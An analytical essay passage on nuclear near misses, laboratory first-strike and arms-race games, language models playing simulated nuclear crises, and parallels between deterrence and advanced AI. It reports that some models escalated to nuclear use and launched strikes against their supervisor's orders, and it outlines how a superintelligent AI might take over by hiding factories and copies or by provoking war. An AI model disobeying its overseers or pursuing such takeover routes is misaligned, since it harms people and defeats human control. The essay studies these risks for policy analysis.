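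Near misses are also hard to interpret because only survivors can count them. Imagine one world in which each serious false alarm has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and another in which the chance is 50%. The chance of surviving ten alarms is about 90% in the first and 0.1% in the second, so by ordinary reasoning, survival is very good evidence of living in the safer world. But survivors in either world would find the same record of ten alarms and no catastrophe. In 2010, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called the resulting gap in the historical record an "anthropic shadow", and warned that it could make people underestimate such risks.

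Philosophers disagree about how large a correction this requires. John Leslie compared the situation to a prisoner surviving a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he is still right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The effect is also weaker for nuclear war than for human extinction, since even a very large war would probably leave survivors who could observe it.

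The early stages of an alarm kill nobody, so the bias hardly affects records of them. In the American figures for 1977 to 1983, there was about one threat assessment conference for every 170 low-level conferences. If the next stage filtered out false alarms equally well, a false alarm would reach an American president about once every two hundred years. But the later stages depend on frightened people with very little time, and the records come from years without a crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis.

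## Experiments with people and with language models

Each historical crisis involved particular leaders, and nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. In a laboratory, researchers can put many pairs of people in the same dangerous position, change one feature at a time and count how many attack. The players risk only money, but their choices can show whether fear alone makes people attack, as Schelling supposed it might in his example of the householder and the burglar.

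### Attacking with nothing to gain

*Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) introduced the first-strike game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns far less from then on and can no longer strike. The attacker gains no money, only safety from the other player.

A player might strike out of spite, because she enjoys hurting a stranger, or out of fear that the stranger is spiteful. Experimenters can separate these motives by disarming one player. The other player then has nothing to fear, so if she strikes, spite is the most likely reason. If strikes are much more common when both players can strike, fear explains the difference. Trust reduces fear, and experimenters can detect it when players who have reason to think well of each other strike less.

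Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of their game to distinguish spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it, and mutual trust made them considerably less hostile. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that fear led up to 80% of the players in that game to strike.

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, reduced the problem to a single decision. In the version that *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* describes, two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and have a minute during which they can press a red button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, makes the other lose 1,000 and disables the other's button. If neither presses, both keep everything. Nearly half attacked when both players had a button, compared with one player in 26 when only one of them had a button.

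Waiting earns a player the most money only if the other player is likely to wait too, although Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes it as the most profitable choice. In the notation of the peace-or-attack game, *V* is 1,500, *F* is 1,400 and *S* is 500. If both players mean to press and each is equally likely to be faster, *W* is 950. The critical risk is then 100/(100 + 450), or about 18%, so a player who thinks an attack is more likely than that does better to press. If half of all players attack, pressing earns 1,175 yen on average and waiting earns 1,000, so the players' fear was justified, but only because so many others shared it. A critical risk of 18% is also far below the one half that peace needs in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model when rivals are slightly unsure of each other.

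*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* repeated the experiment. When both players could attack, 57% did, but so did 32% of those who faced no threat. Spite, curiosity or confusion may therefore be more common than the original figure of one in 26 suggested. Players then also got a blue button, which they could press to protect their own money. Of those who faced a threat, 46% pressed the blue button and only 13% pressed the red one to attack, about the same as the 17% who attacked when they faced no threat. Once players could protect themselves without attacking, the threat no longer produced extra attacks. A secure second strike is supposed to reduce a government's incentive to attack first in the same way.

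Simunovic sorted players into arbitrary groups and found that they attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) predicted that people would attack most when they faced a group of three, because earlier research had found that groups frighten people. Instead, the attack rate was highest when a group of three faced one person. One explanation it discusses is that the two sides' attacks were not equally effective, which would make relative power the cause.

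### Buying weapons, hiding them and trading

Abbink, Dong and Huang added an arms race to the first-strike game. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, every player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could also

- buy one weapon for AU$1, which worked from the next round onwards
- strike at the other player for AU$1.50.

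The 13th round allowed only a last strike. If the player with more weapons struck, the other lost all earlier lottery earnings, received only 10% of later ones and could not strike again. If both players had the same number of weapons, a strike by either wiped out both. A player with fewer weapons who struck wiped out only himself. The instructions avoided military language and called the weapons "tokens".

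Players who care only about money, and who expect the same of each other, should never strike or buy a weapon. In the last round a strike costs AU$1.50 and earns nothing, so nobody strikes. Nobody therefore needs to buy a weapon in round 12, and with no arms race to cut short, nobody has a reason to strike then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

The students behaved very differently. The table compares a baseline game with three variations. In one, players could not see each other's weapons. In another, one player began with half a weapon, so the two could never be equal. In the third, one player had the same head start, but the players could trade.

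| Version | Pairs with a strike | Players wiped out | Pairs with both players wiped out | Average spending on weapons per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 of 29 (45%) | 13 of 58 | 0 | AU$7.22 |
| Hidden weapons | 3 of 29 (10%) | 6 of 58 | 3 | AU$7.60 |
| Head start | 21 of 30 (70%) | 21 of 60 | 0 | AU$2.43 |
| Head start and trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | 7 of 52 | 0 | AU$3.27 |

In 12 of the baseline pairs, both players bought a weapon in every round, stayed equal and never struck. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike. Nine leaders struck as soon as they were one weapon ahead. A balance of terror kept the peace for as long as players maintained it, but maintaining it was expensive. Players in the baseline pairs that stayed peaceful each spent AU$10.38 on average, between a quarter and a half of what the lotteries could have paid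 over 12 rounds.

A strike cost less than two weapons, so a player who expected the race to continue could save money by ending it. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge this possible motive, so not every strike was due to fear of attack. Three baseline players also struck in the last round, when they had no later rounds to protect, which looks like spite. In a survey after the baseline and hidden games, 82% of the players who had bought weapons said they bought them for their own security, and fewer than 5% said they had meant to strike. People may be reluctant to admit aggression, but their purchases fit their answers. Players who could not see each other's weapons bought just as many, even though hidden weapons could not deter an attack.

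Hiding the weapons made strikes much rarer. In 16 of the pairs with hidden weapons, one player was ahead at some point without either of them knowing it, and no leader struck. Anyone thinking of attacking had to consider that the other player might be equally well armed, in which case the attack would ruin both. All three strikes in this version ruined both players, though one happened because a student pressed the button by mistake in the first round.

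Secrecy made the pairs more stable in one sense and less stable in the other. It reduced the likelihood of attack by about three quarters, and fewer players lost their money (6 with hidden weapons, against 13 with visible ones). But all three strikes with hidden weapons ruined both players, while none of the 13 strikes with visible weapons did. Three strikes are too few to support a general rule.

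The head start had the opposite effect, though the increase in strikes over the baseline only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed peaceful kept a gap of at least one and a half weapons, whereas 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was half a weapon and the weaker player could soon overtake. This fits Chassang and Padró i Miquel's finding that clear superiority can be safer than near equality. However, players with the head start made nine of those 15 strikes in the first round, when no other gap was possible, which weakens this evidence.

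In the trading version, the two players had a minute in each round to agree on how to divide AU$7. If they failed, they received their lottery earnings instead. They nearly always agreed, usually on an even split. A strike ended all further trade, so trade increased the value of peace, *V* in the earlier notation, and the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% to 27%. Bargaining failed in four of 228 attempts among the peaceful pairs, but in three of 17 among the pairs that later had a strike. Quarrels about money may have led to attacks, though three failures are weak evidence. Trade did not reduce spending on weapons, so some players who traded peacefully still armed themselves.

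These results concern relative power. A lead of half a weapon was enough to disarm the opponent completely, whether the players had one weapon each or eleven. In Skaperdas's formula for the chance of winning, this amounts to unlimited decisiveness. A nuclear-armed state with fewer warheads than its rival can still retaliate, so peace between such states depends less on equal numbers than it did in the game. Every strike also did the same kind of damage, so the game cannot show whether deadlier weapons would have made the students more careful or more frightened.

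### Changing how much harm the players can do

Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988), in *Coercive Capability in Conflict*, ran two experiments in which pairs of bargainers exchanged offers and could also threaten and punish each other. They varied how much damage the punishments did, to test two theories against each other. According to bilateral deterrence theory, equally strong bargainers who can hurt each other badly will punish less, because each fears retaliation. According to conflict spiral theory, they will punish more. Unequal bargainers should punish more than equal ones if deterrence theory is right, and less if spiral theory is right. The results supported deterrence theory and generally contradicted spiral theory.

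Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, generalised from this and related research. He objected to treating power as a fixed sum, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. For example, a union can build up its strike fund while management builds up stocks to outlast a strike, and each is then better able to hurt the other. Lawler proposed that more total power in a relationship leads to fewer hostile tactics, and that unequal power leads to more. His distinction between total and unequal power is very close to the one between absolute and relative power.

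The proposition covers more than destruction, because Lawler also counts the potential loss of a valuable partner as a form of power. The experiments also took place within a negotiation, where punishment was one of many possible moves. In the first-strike game, by contrast, an attack removes the victim's ability to retaliate, and fear drives people to attack. The two sets of results are compatible if great power to hurt restrains people who expect to be able to retaliate but alarms those who don't.

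*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) came closer to testing the destructiveness of war itself. A rising player and a declining player divide two equal sums of money, one after the other. Each time, the rising player makes an offer and the declining player either accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight takes both sums, and both players pay a cost *C*. The declining player is more likely to win a fight over the first sum, and the rising player is more likely to win one over the second.

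Let each sum be worth 1 and let *P* be the declining player's chance of winning the early fight. Fighting early is worth 2*P* − *C* to him. Peace is worth at most 1, because once the rising player is stronger she has no need to offer him any of the second sum. If both care only about money, war is therefore unavoidable when

2*P* − *C* > 1.

Suppose *P* is 0.8. If *C* is 0.2, fighting is worth 1.4 and no offer can prevent it. If *C* is 0.8, fighting is worth 0.8 and a generous first offer prevents it.

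In the experiment, low fighting costs made these wars more common, and high costs almost eliminated them when the rising player offered as much as possible at the first stage. Wars were also less frequent when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could commit to a later offer, when the players could message each other beforehand, and when the same two people met repeatedly. Most of these differences were much smaller than the theory predicts.

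The cost *C* measures absolute harm, as the cost of conflict φ does in Baliga and Sjöström's model, so the experiment supports the view that more destructive wars are less likely. But peace also depended on a generous offer, which governments do not always make. Abbink and colleagues let only the declining player start a fight, to exclude the fear of surprise attack, which is the main reason why greater destructiveness might make war more likely. The costs were also moderate. Each side's cost was always less than one of the two sums, so the winner of even the worst fight finished with more than half of all the money, a profit nobody expects from a nuclear war.

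In two of the formal models, danger is greatest at intermediate levels of destructiveness. An experiment to look for that peak would have to give players reason to fear a surprise attack and vary the damage from slight to total. Abbink and colleagues suggested a similar game in 2019, in which the damage from a strike would grow with the number of weapons.

### Small stakes and pairs of strangers

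Students in the arms race experiment earned about AU$31.50 on average, and it is unclear which way such small stakes distort the results. The experiments may make people look too aggressive, because someone who would wipe out a stranger's earnings might never consider killing a stranger. But if fear drives pre-emptive attacks, the experiments may understate how strong that fear would be in a real crisis, because losing AU$30 is much less frightening than losing a city.

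The students were also anonymous and, in the arms race game, could not explain themselves, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev could send each other messages. But the experimenters spent an average of 25 minutes per session making sure everyone understood the rules, and a commander like Savitsky had no such help. Abbink and colleagues suggest that state leaders with expert advisers might reason their way to peace without weapons more easily than students do. The Kargil war is a reason to doubt this, since trained officers planned it.

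The percentages are therefore very weak evidence about the yearly risk of a real attack. But the experiments show that people with no quarrel, hatred or prospect of gain will attack each other because they fear each other, so destructive power can be dangerous even without greed or malice.

Nearly all these games also involve just two sides, so they leave out the danger from a rare malicious person among many holders of destructive power. They do not test whether a large system would survive, because when one pair destroys itself, the other pairs keep playing.

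### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models cost little to run, so researchers can use them to simulate long, complicated crises that would be hard to stage with people. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early study in 2024, in which models acted as the military or foreign-policy decision-makers of different countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model showed some initial escalation and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common than escalation.

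Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. The two imaginary countries resembled the superpowers of about 1960, and one had 1,944 nuclear warheads while the other had 347 but a larger army. In each turn, both models first assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

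The paper uses the figure of 95% for both nuclear threats and nuclear use, and accounts of the study disagree about which it refers to. In 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The paper also reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95% of games, meaning that at least one side took an action with a value of at least 450, the value of a limited nuclear strike. However, two of the higher options, at 850 and 950, are threats against the enemy's homeland, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything would still count as having used nuclear weapons.

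The true figure for nuclear use is probably a little lower than 95%, but still high. Payne mentions three times when a model threatened a strategic attack and neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games, and neither side used one later, then models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. The only game that stayed well short of nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, in which neither copy went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

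All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and a simulated accident escalated the choice to all-out war. Payne had given every action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than intended, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Two of them led to all-out war because a decision had already brought the crisis close to it, which partly supports Schelling's view that wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents.

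Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after a quarter of the actions at the nuclear level, and after an action of 450 or more they did so in four of 28 cases. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the original positions, which accounted for 7% of all choices.

### How far the rules produced the escalation

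The scoring encouraged this behaviour. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear attacks weakened both sides' forces, but dead civilians and ruined cities did not count. Nuclear war counted as a defeat for both sides only if both chose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win.

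In the peace-or-attack game, that amounts to making *F* larger than *V*, so deterrence fails even between perfectly informed rivals. Payne compares the structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did not see the scores for each option, but they could see how territory changed after each turn, and a sensible player would have learned that restraint loses. The low success rate of threats is therefore weak evidence against deterrence in a world where retaliation destroys the attacker. It is also not very surprising that the models made no concessions, since each one risked losing territory to a rival that was still advancing.

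The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both models read that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. This is Bostrom's "safe first strike" world, presented to the players as fact, and Gemini chose all-out war in it on the fourth turn. Claude began the same scenario by returning to the original positions, because the intelligence about an imminent attack seemed unreliable. The models also received personalities to play. One leader was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so when Gemini wrote in that role that its unpredictability was a useful tool, it was at least partly following its instructions. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it led. That is a fair answer about the differences between models, but it does not show how any of them would behave without an assigned personality.

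GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in only one of its six appearances in open-ended games, but in all eight in games with a deadline. Its share of wins rose from zero to 75%. Payne suspects that training had taught it to prefer restraint, and that this preference gave way when defeat was otherwise certain. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including the one about a safe first strike and one in which defeat meant the destruction of the government. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the story cannot be fully separated.

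Without human players in the same game, it is also hard to tell whether the models were unusually aggressive. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. The experts, however, were also only playing a game. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. A model may write convincingly about a leader's fear, but it doesn't face the losses that a real leader would. In the laboratory games, fear was the main reason people attacked, so a player without fear might lack a reason to strike first as well as a reason to hold back.

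Later work has not removed these doubts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes tests of 12 models from 2024 and 2025, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not reduce the danger. It adds that no one can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Companies have since replaced all three models that Payne tested, so the particular styles he found may already be out of date.

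The most useful comparison in Payne's study is between games with the same weapons and story but different players. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, and GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in a 19-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, although one of them was slowly losing territory throughout. With only one game for each pairing, luck may explain part of the difference. But if any of the difference is real, the same destructive power can be stable among some agents and unstable among others, consistent with the conditional form of the claim. Payne used the same two arsenals in every game, so the study cannot show whether deadlier arsenals would have made any of the players more careful.

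## The comparison between nuclear weapons and advanced AI

AI could add to destructive power in two ways. People could use it to do things that once took a large team of experts, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into the control system of a power grid. Or an AI system could choose targets itself, as the models did in Payne's simulated crises. This could happen because its owners gave it that authority or because they lost control of it. The history of nuclear weapons is a guide to either case only to the extent that AI shares the features that made nuclear deterrence work.

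### How many would hold the power

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, 81 years after the first test, largely because bomb material is so hard to make. Training a frontier AI model is also difficult and expensive, since it takes huge numbers of specialised chips. But the finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) places AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would keep out a determined and well-resourced state. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, whereas in 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, found that published models were six to ten months behind the best ones in cyber skills. Later tests showed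 a narrower gap, though AISI does not assume that published models will match the latest advances as quickly.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to control advanced chips as they control enriched uranium, with licences, inspections and chips that can report their location. These controls would be less effective against someone who had stolen a trained model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

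Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to other countries what each chip had been used for. If inspectors examined one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single compromised device. Aarne and Petrie note that one such device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. Controlling chips therefore looks better at preventing secret training than at stopping the spread of existing models.

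### Tracing an attack and surviving it

A government that fires a missile can expect its victim to know where it came from. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be harder to trace, which would make them more tempting. Suppose an attack would bring a government 10 units of benefit and retaliation would do it 30 units of harm. If the victim is certain to identify the attacker, the attack is a net loss of 20. If the victim has only a 25% chance of doing so, the expected harm from retaliation is 7.5 and the attack is a net gain of 2.5. Threatening a much more destructive reply would restore deterrence in theory, but a victim who is unsure whom to blame might not dare to carry it out, or might destroy the wrong country.

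AI might also help an attacker prevent retaliation altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues call a weapon a "superweapon" if it would give one state a decisive advantage. Some superweapons, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a rival's infrastructure, would leave nuclear deterrence intact. Others would undo it by locating missile submarines and mobile launchers or by intercepting whatever the victim managed to fire.

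If all 41 of the American submarines that McNamara described in 1967 were at sea, and an attacker had a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the rest, at least one submarine, with its 16 missiles, would survive 98.7% of the time. If the attacker's chance rose to 99%, at least one would survive only 34% of the time. No state is known to have anything like this ability, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that a rival had it could undermine deterrence. A government that feared losing its weapons would have to take more ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

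This danger comes from relative power. Deterrence would fail because one side could no longer do great harm to the other, so the danger is not evidence that great absolute destructive power destabilises a system. If anything, it suggests that two rivals are safer when both keep that power.

### AI in nuclear command

According to Kimball, the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems to process more information more quickly. He fears this will leave less time for human judgement. Barrett and colleagues' formula for false alarms suggests that the effect depends on what AI speeds up. If AI halves both the time leaders have to decide and the time staff need to check a warning, the share of false alarms still unresolved at the deadline stays the same. If it makes attacks faster but does not help staff check warnings, that share rises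 steeply.

Speed also doesn't help if people trust a wrong answer. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's analysis to one's own judgement. Petrov and the NORAD staff recognised false alarms because they doubted one system's warning and compared it with data from others. An AI tool that merged all the sources into one confident assessment could make such doubts harder to raise. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that developers might train AI systems to be more reliable than frightened officials.

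Governments increasingly agree that a human must authorise any nuclear launch. Kimball considers this principle necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on what it means. A president who picks from a list of options compiled by software has formally made the decision, even if the list left out the best way to end the crisis. Kimball suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

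### Whether racing gives rivals a reason to attack

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build such AI are also reasons to expect a war. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to be true, superintelligence would have to arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome their nuclear deterrents.

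A nuclear-armed rival that believed this would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and would have to act before the project was finished. It could stop short of all-out nuclear war and attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the American response would be limited. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand how valuable superintelligence was, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals believed they might win the race themselves. They think secrecy is probably impossible on the necessary scale, and the United States might lose a race that its rivals believe they can win.

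Advocates of racing often see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a mutual race 2, racing alone 4, and being left behind 0, so each side does better to race whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the value of a mutual race to 1 to account for risks such as war and loss of control. This alone does not remove the dilemma, because racing is still worth 4 rather than 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side races.

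The dilemma disappears if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the rival might bomb the data centre or the winner might lose control of its AI, a government should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as the peace-or-attack game when peace is worth more than a surprise attack. They think governments could build the necessary trust through inspections, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

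Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A very advanced system might overwhelm a country with today's AI but not a country only slightly behind. Rivals could steal the leader's model or train their own on its outputs. Turning better AI into military strength would also still require manufacturing large numbers of weapons. However, if AI can speed up AI research, a small lead might grow quickly, and they leave open how likely that is.

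If a small lead is not decisive, rivals also have less reason to attack the leader. The case against racing does not depend on knowing whether a small lead is decisive, because the benefit of leading and the risk of being attacked largely shrink together. The case is weakest if the lead would be decisive and rivals failed to notice it in time.

Racing can also make governments accept more danger from their own projects. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test. They fear that governments in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher risk of losing control. If two independent projects each carried a 10% risk, the chance of losing control of at least one would be 19%.

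### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack that alarms Katzke and Futerman could be a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Its rivals have reason to stop the project in either case. If every state expects its rivals to act on that reason, none should make the attempt.

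Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- spying on the project
- covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders to tamper with the training data
- open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply
- missile strikes on data centres
- wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

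Sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, so it is closer to Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor than to nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish an attack after it has happened. The rule given earlier for such attacks, (*a* − *b*)*L* > *C*, shows both why the threat of sabotage is credible and why it is dangerous. Suppose that a government would lose 1,000 if a rival's project succeeded, and 5 by covertly sabotaging it. Sabotage is then worthwhile if it reduces the project's chance of success by more than half a percentage point. Sabotaging almost any large project that the government could not inspect might meet that test.

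False alarms add to this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state should expect sabotage if *any* rival considers its project too dangerous. If each of five rivals independently had a 5% chance per year of mistaking an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one and attacking it, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be 23%. They answer that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. This is a sensible remedy, but it makes MAIM depend on the kind of verification it was supposed to do without.

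Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to be easy to hide. Hidden sabotage is less provocative, but it is also less useful as a deterrent, because a government that blamed its own engineers would try again. A government whose project failed by chance might also suspect a rival.

Open attacks could escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance what each step on the escalation ladder means and to build data centres far from cities. They consider missile strikes probably unnecessary and want better cyberweapons so that states don't have to use them. Katzke and Futerman see a danger in the milder options because, as in the stability–instability paradox, an attack is easier to choose when it seems unlikely to provoke full retaliation. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 suggests that an escalation ladder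 can be hard to follow in practice.

Sabotage may only delay a project, as the Iraqi case suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff would be temporary and hope that states would use the time to agree on inspections. MAIM is most plausible while frontier AI depends on a few enormous data centres. It would be much weaker if developers could train dangerous models on fewer chips, and it offers little protection against someone who already has a copy of such a model.

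### A world with many powerful AI systems

If nobody prevents superintelligence, several superintelligent systems might exist at once. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this would probably be safer for humanity than having a single dominant system. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single system probably won't share them, but about ten in a hundred should, and people might survive by forming coalitions with those ten, much as small states do with larger ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that long wars between the systems could kill human bystanders.

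The argument assumes that a friendly minority could protect people. If a single system could destroy everything, the most hostile one would matter more than the average. If each of the 90 unfriendly systems had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in the first year would be about 60%. Great absolute destructive power therefore weakens the case for having many systems, for the same reason that a million holders of such a weapon would be more dangerous than nine.

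Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether many systems could coexist at all. In their basic model, the first system can eliminate the second if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the second system appears. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second system appears 15 days after the first and it needs 3 days to build a defence, it is safe by day 18 and both survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the first system wins easily. They tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences and lags to be long, which would favour a single winner. The basic model leaves out retaliation, however, so it does not show whether threats could stop a system that was able to attack.

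The risk of being caught might deter an attempt to take over the world, as it often deters attackers in everyday life. A takeover would require many steps, and defenders might need to notice only one of them. If each of 50 steps carried an independent 5% chance of detection, the attacker would have about an 8% chance of finishing unnoticed. A larger attack would usually give defenders more to notice, and a severe enough punishment could make it not worth attempting.

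The reply is that this assumes the victims would survive the attack and could find and punish the attacker. A superintelligent attacker might build hidden factories underground or in space, store backup copies of itself in many places, and strike with a weapon nobody had anticipated. It might even provoke a nuclear war between human governments to weaken them. Such a system could lose everything its enemies knew about and still carry on, so in effect it would have a secure second-strike capability and its victims would not.

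An AI system may not value its own survival as a human leader does. Threatening to destroy one copy might not deter it if other copies could pursue the same goal, so a threat would have to endanger the goal itself. A system that expected its developers to replace it within months might attack before it was ready, because it would lose its chance if it waited.

Much of this disagreement is about how far rivals lag behind the leading system. Hidden factories need energy, materials and time, and rival systems of similar ability would be looking for them. Detection and punishment are therefore more likely to work among systems that are nearly equal, and much less likely to work against one with a long lead.

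### Cyberattacks as a current test

AI systems can already carry out some cyberattacks on their own. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a much harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into that network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

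| Test | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, each attempt cost only $168, so a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 of them. Zero Energy, by contrast, took five months to design, build and secure.

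OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers its results for both Astra models consistent with that rating. OpenAI has nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra as a product, with safeguards, so a commercial model can also be a potential weapon. This casts doubt on Katzke and Futerman's expectation that inspectors could easily distinguish civilian AI from a dangerous military project. The models still have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware but none in the highest category.

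Capability does not translate directly into damage. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that month that researchers had found the flaws during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were trying to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes.

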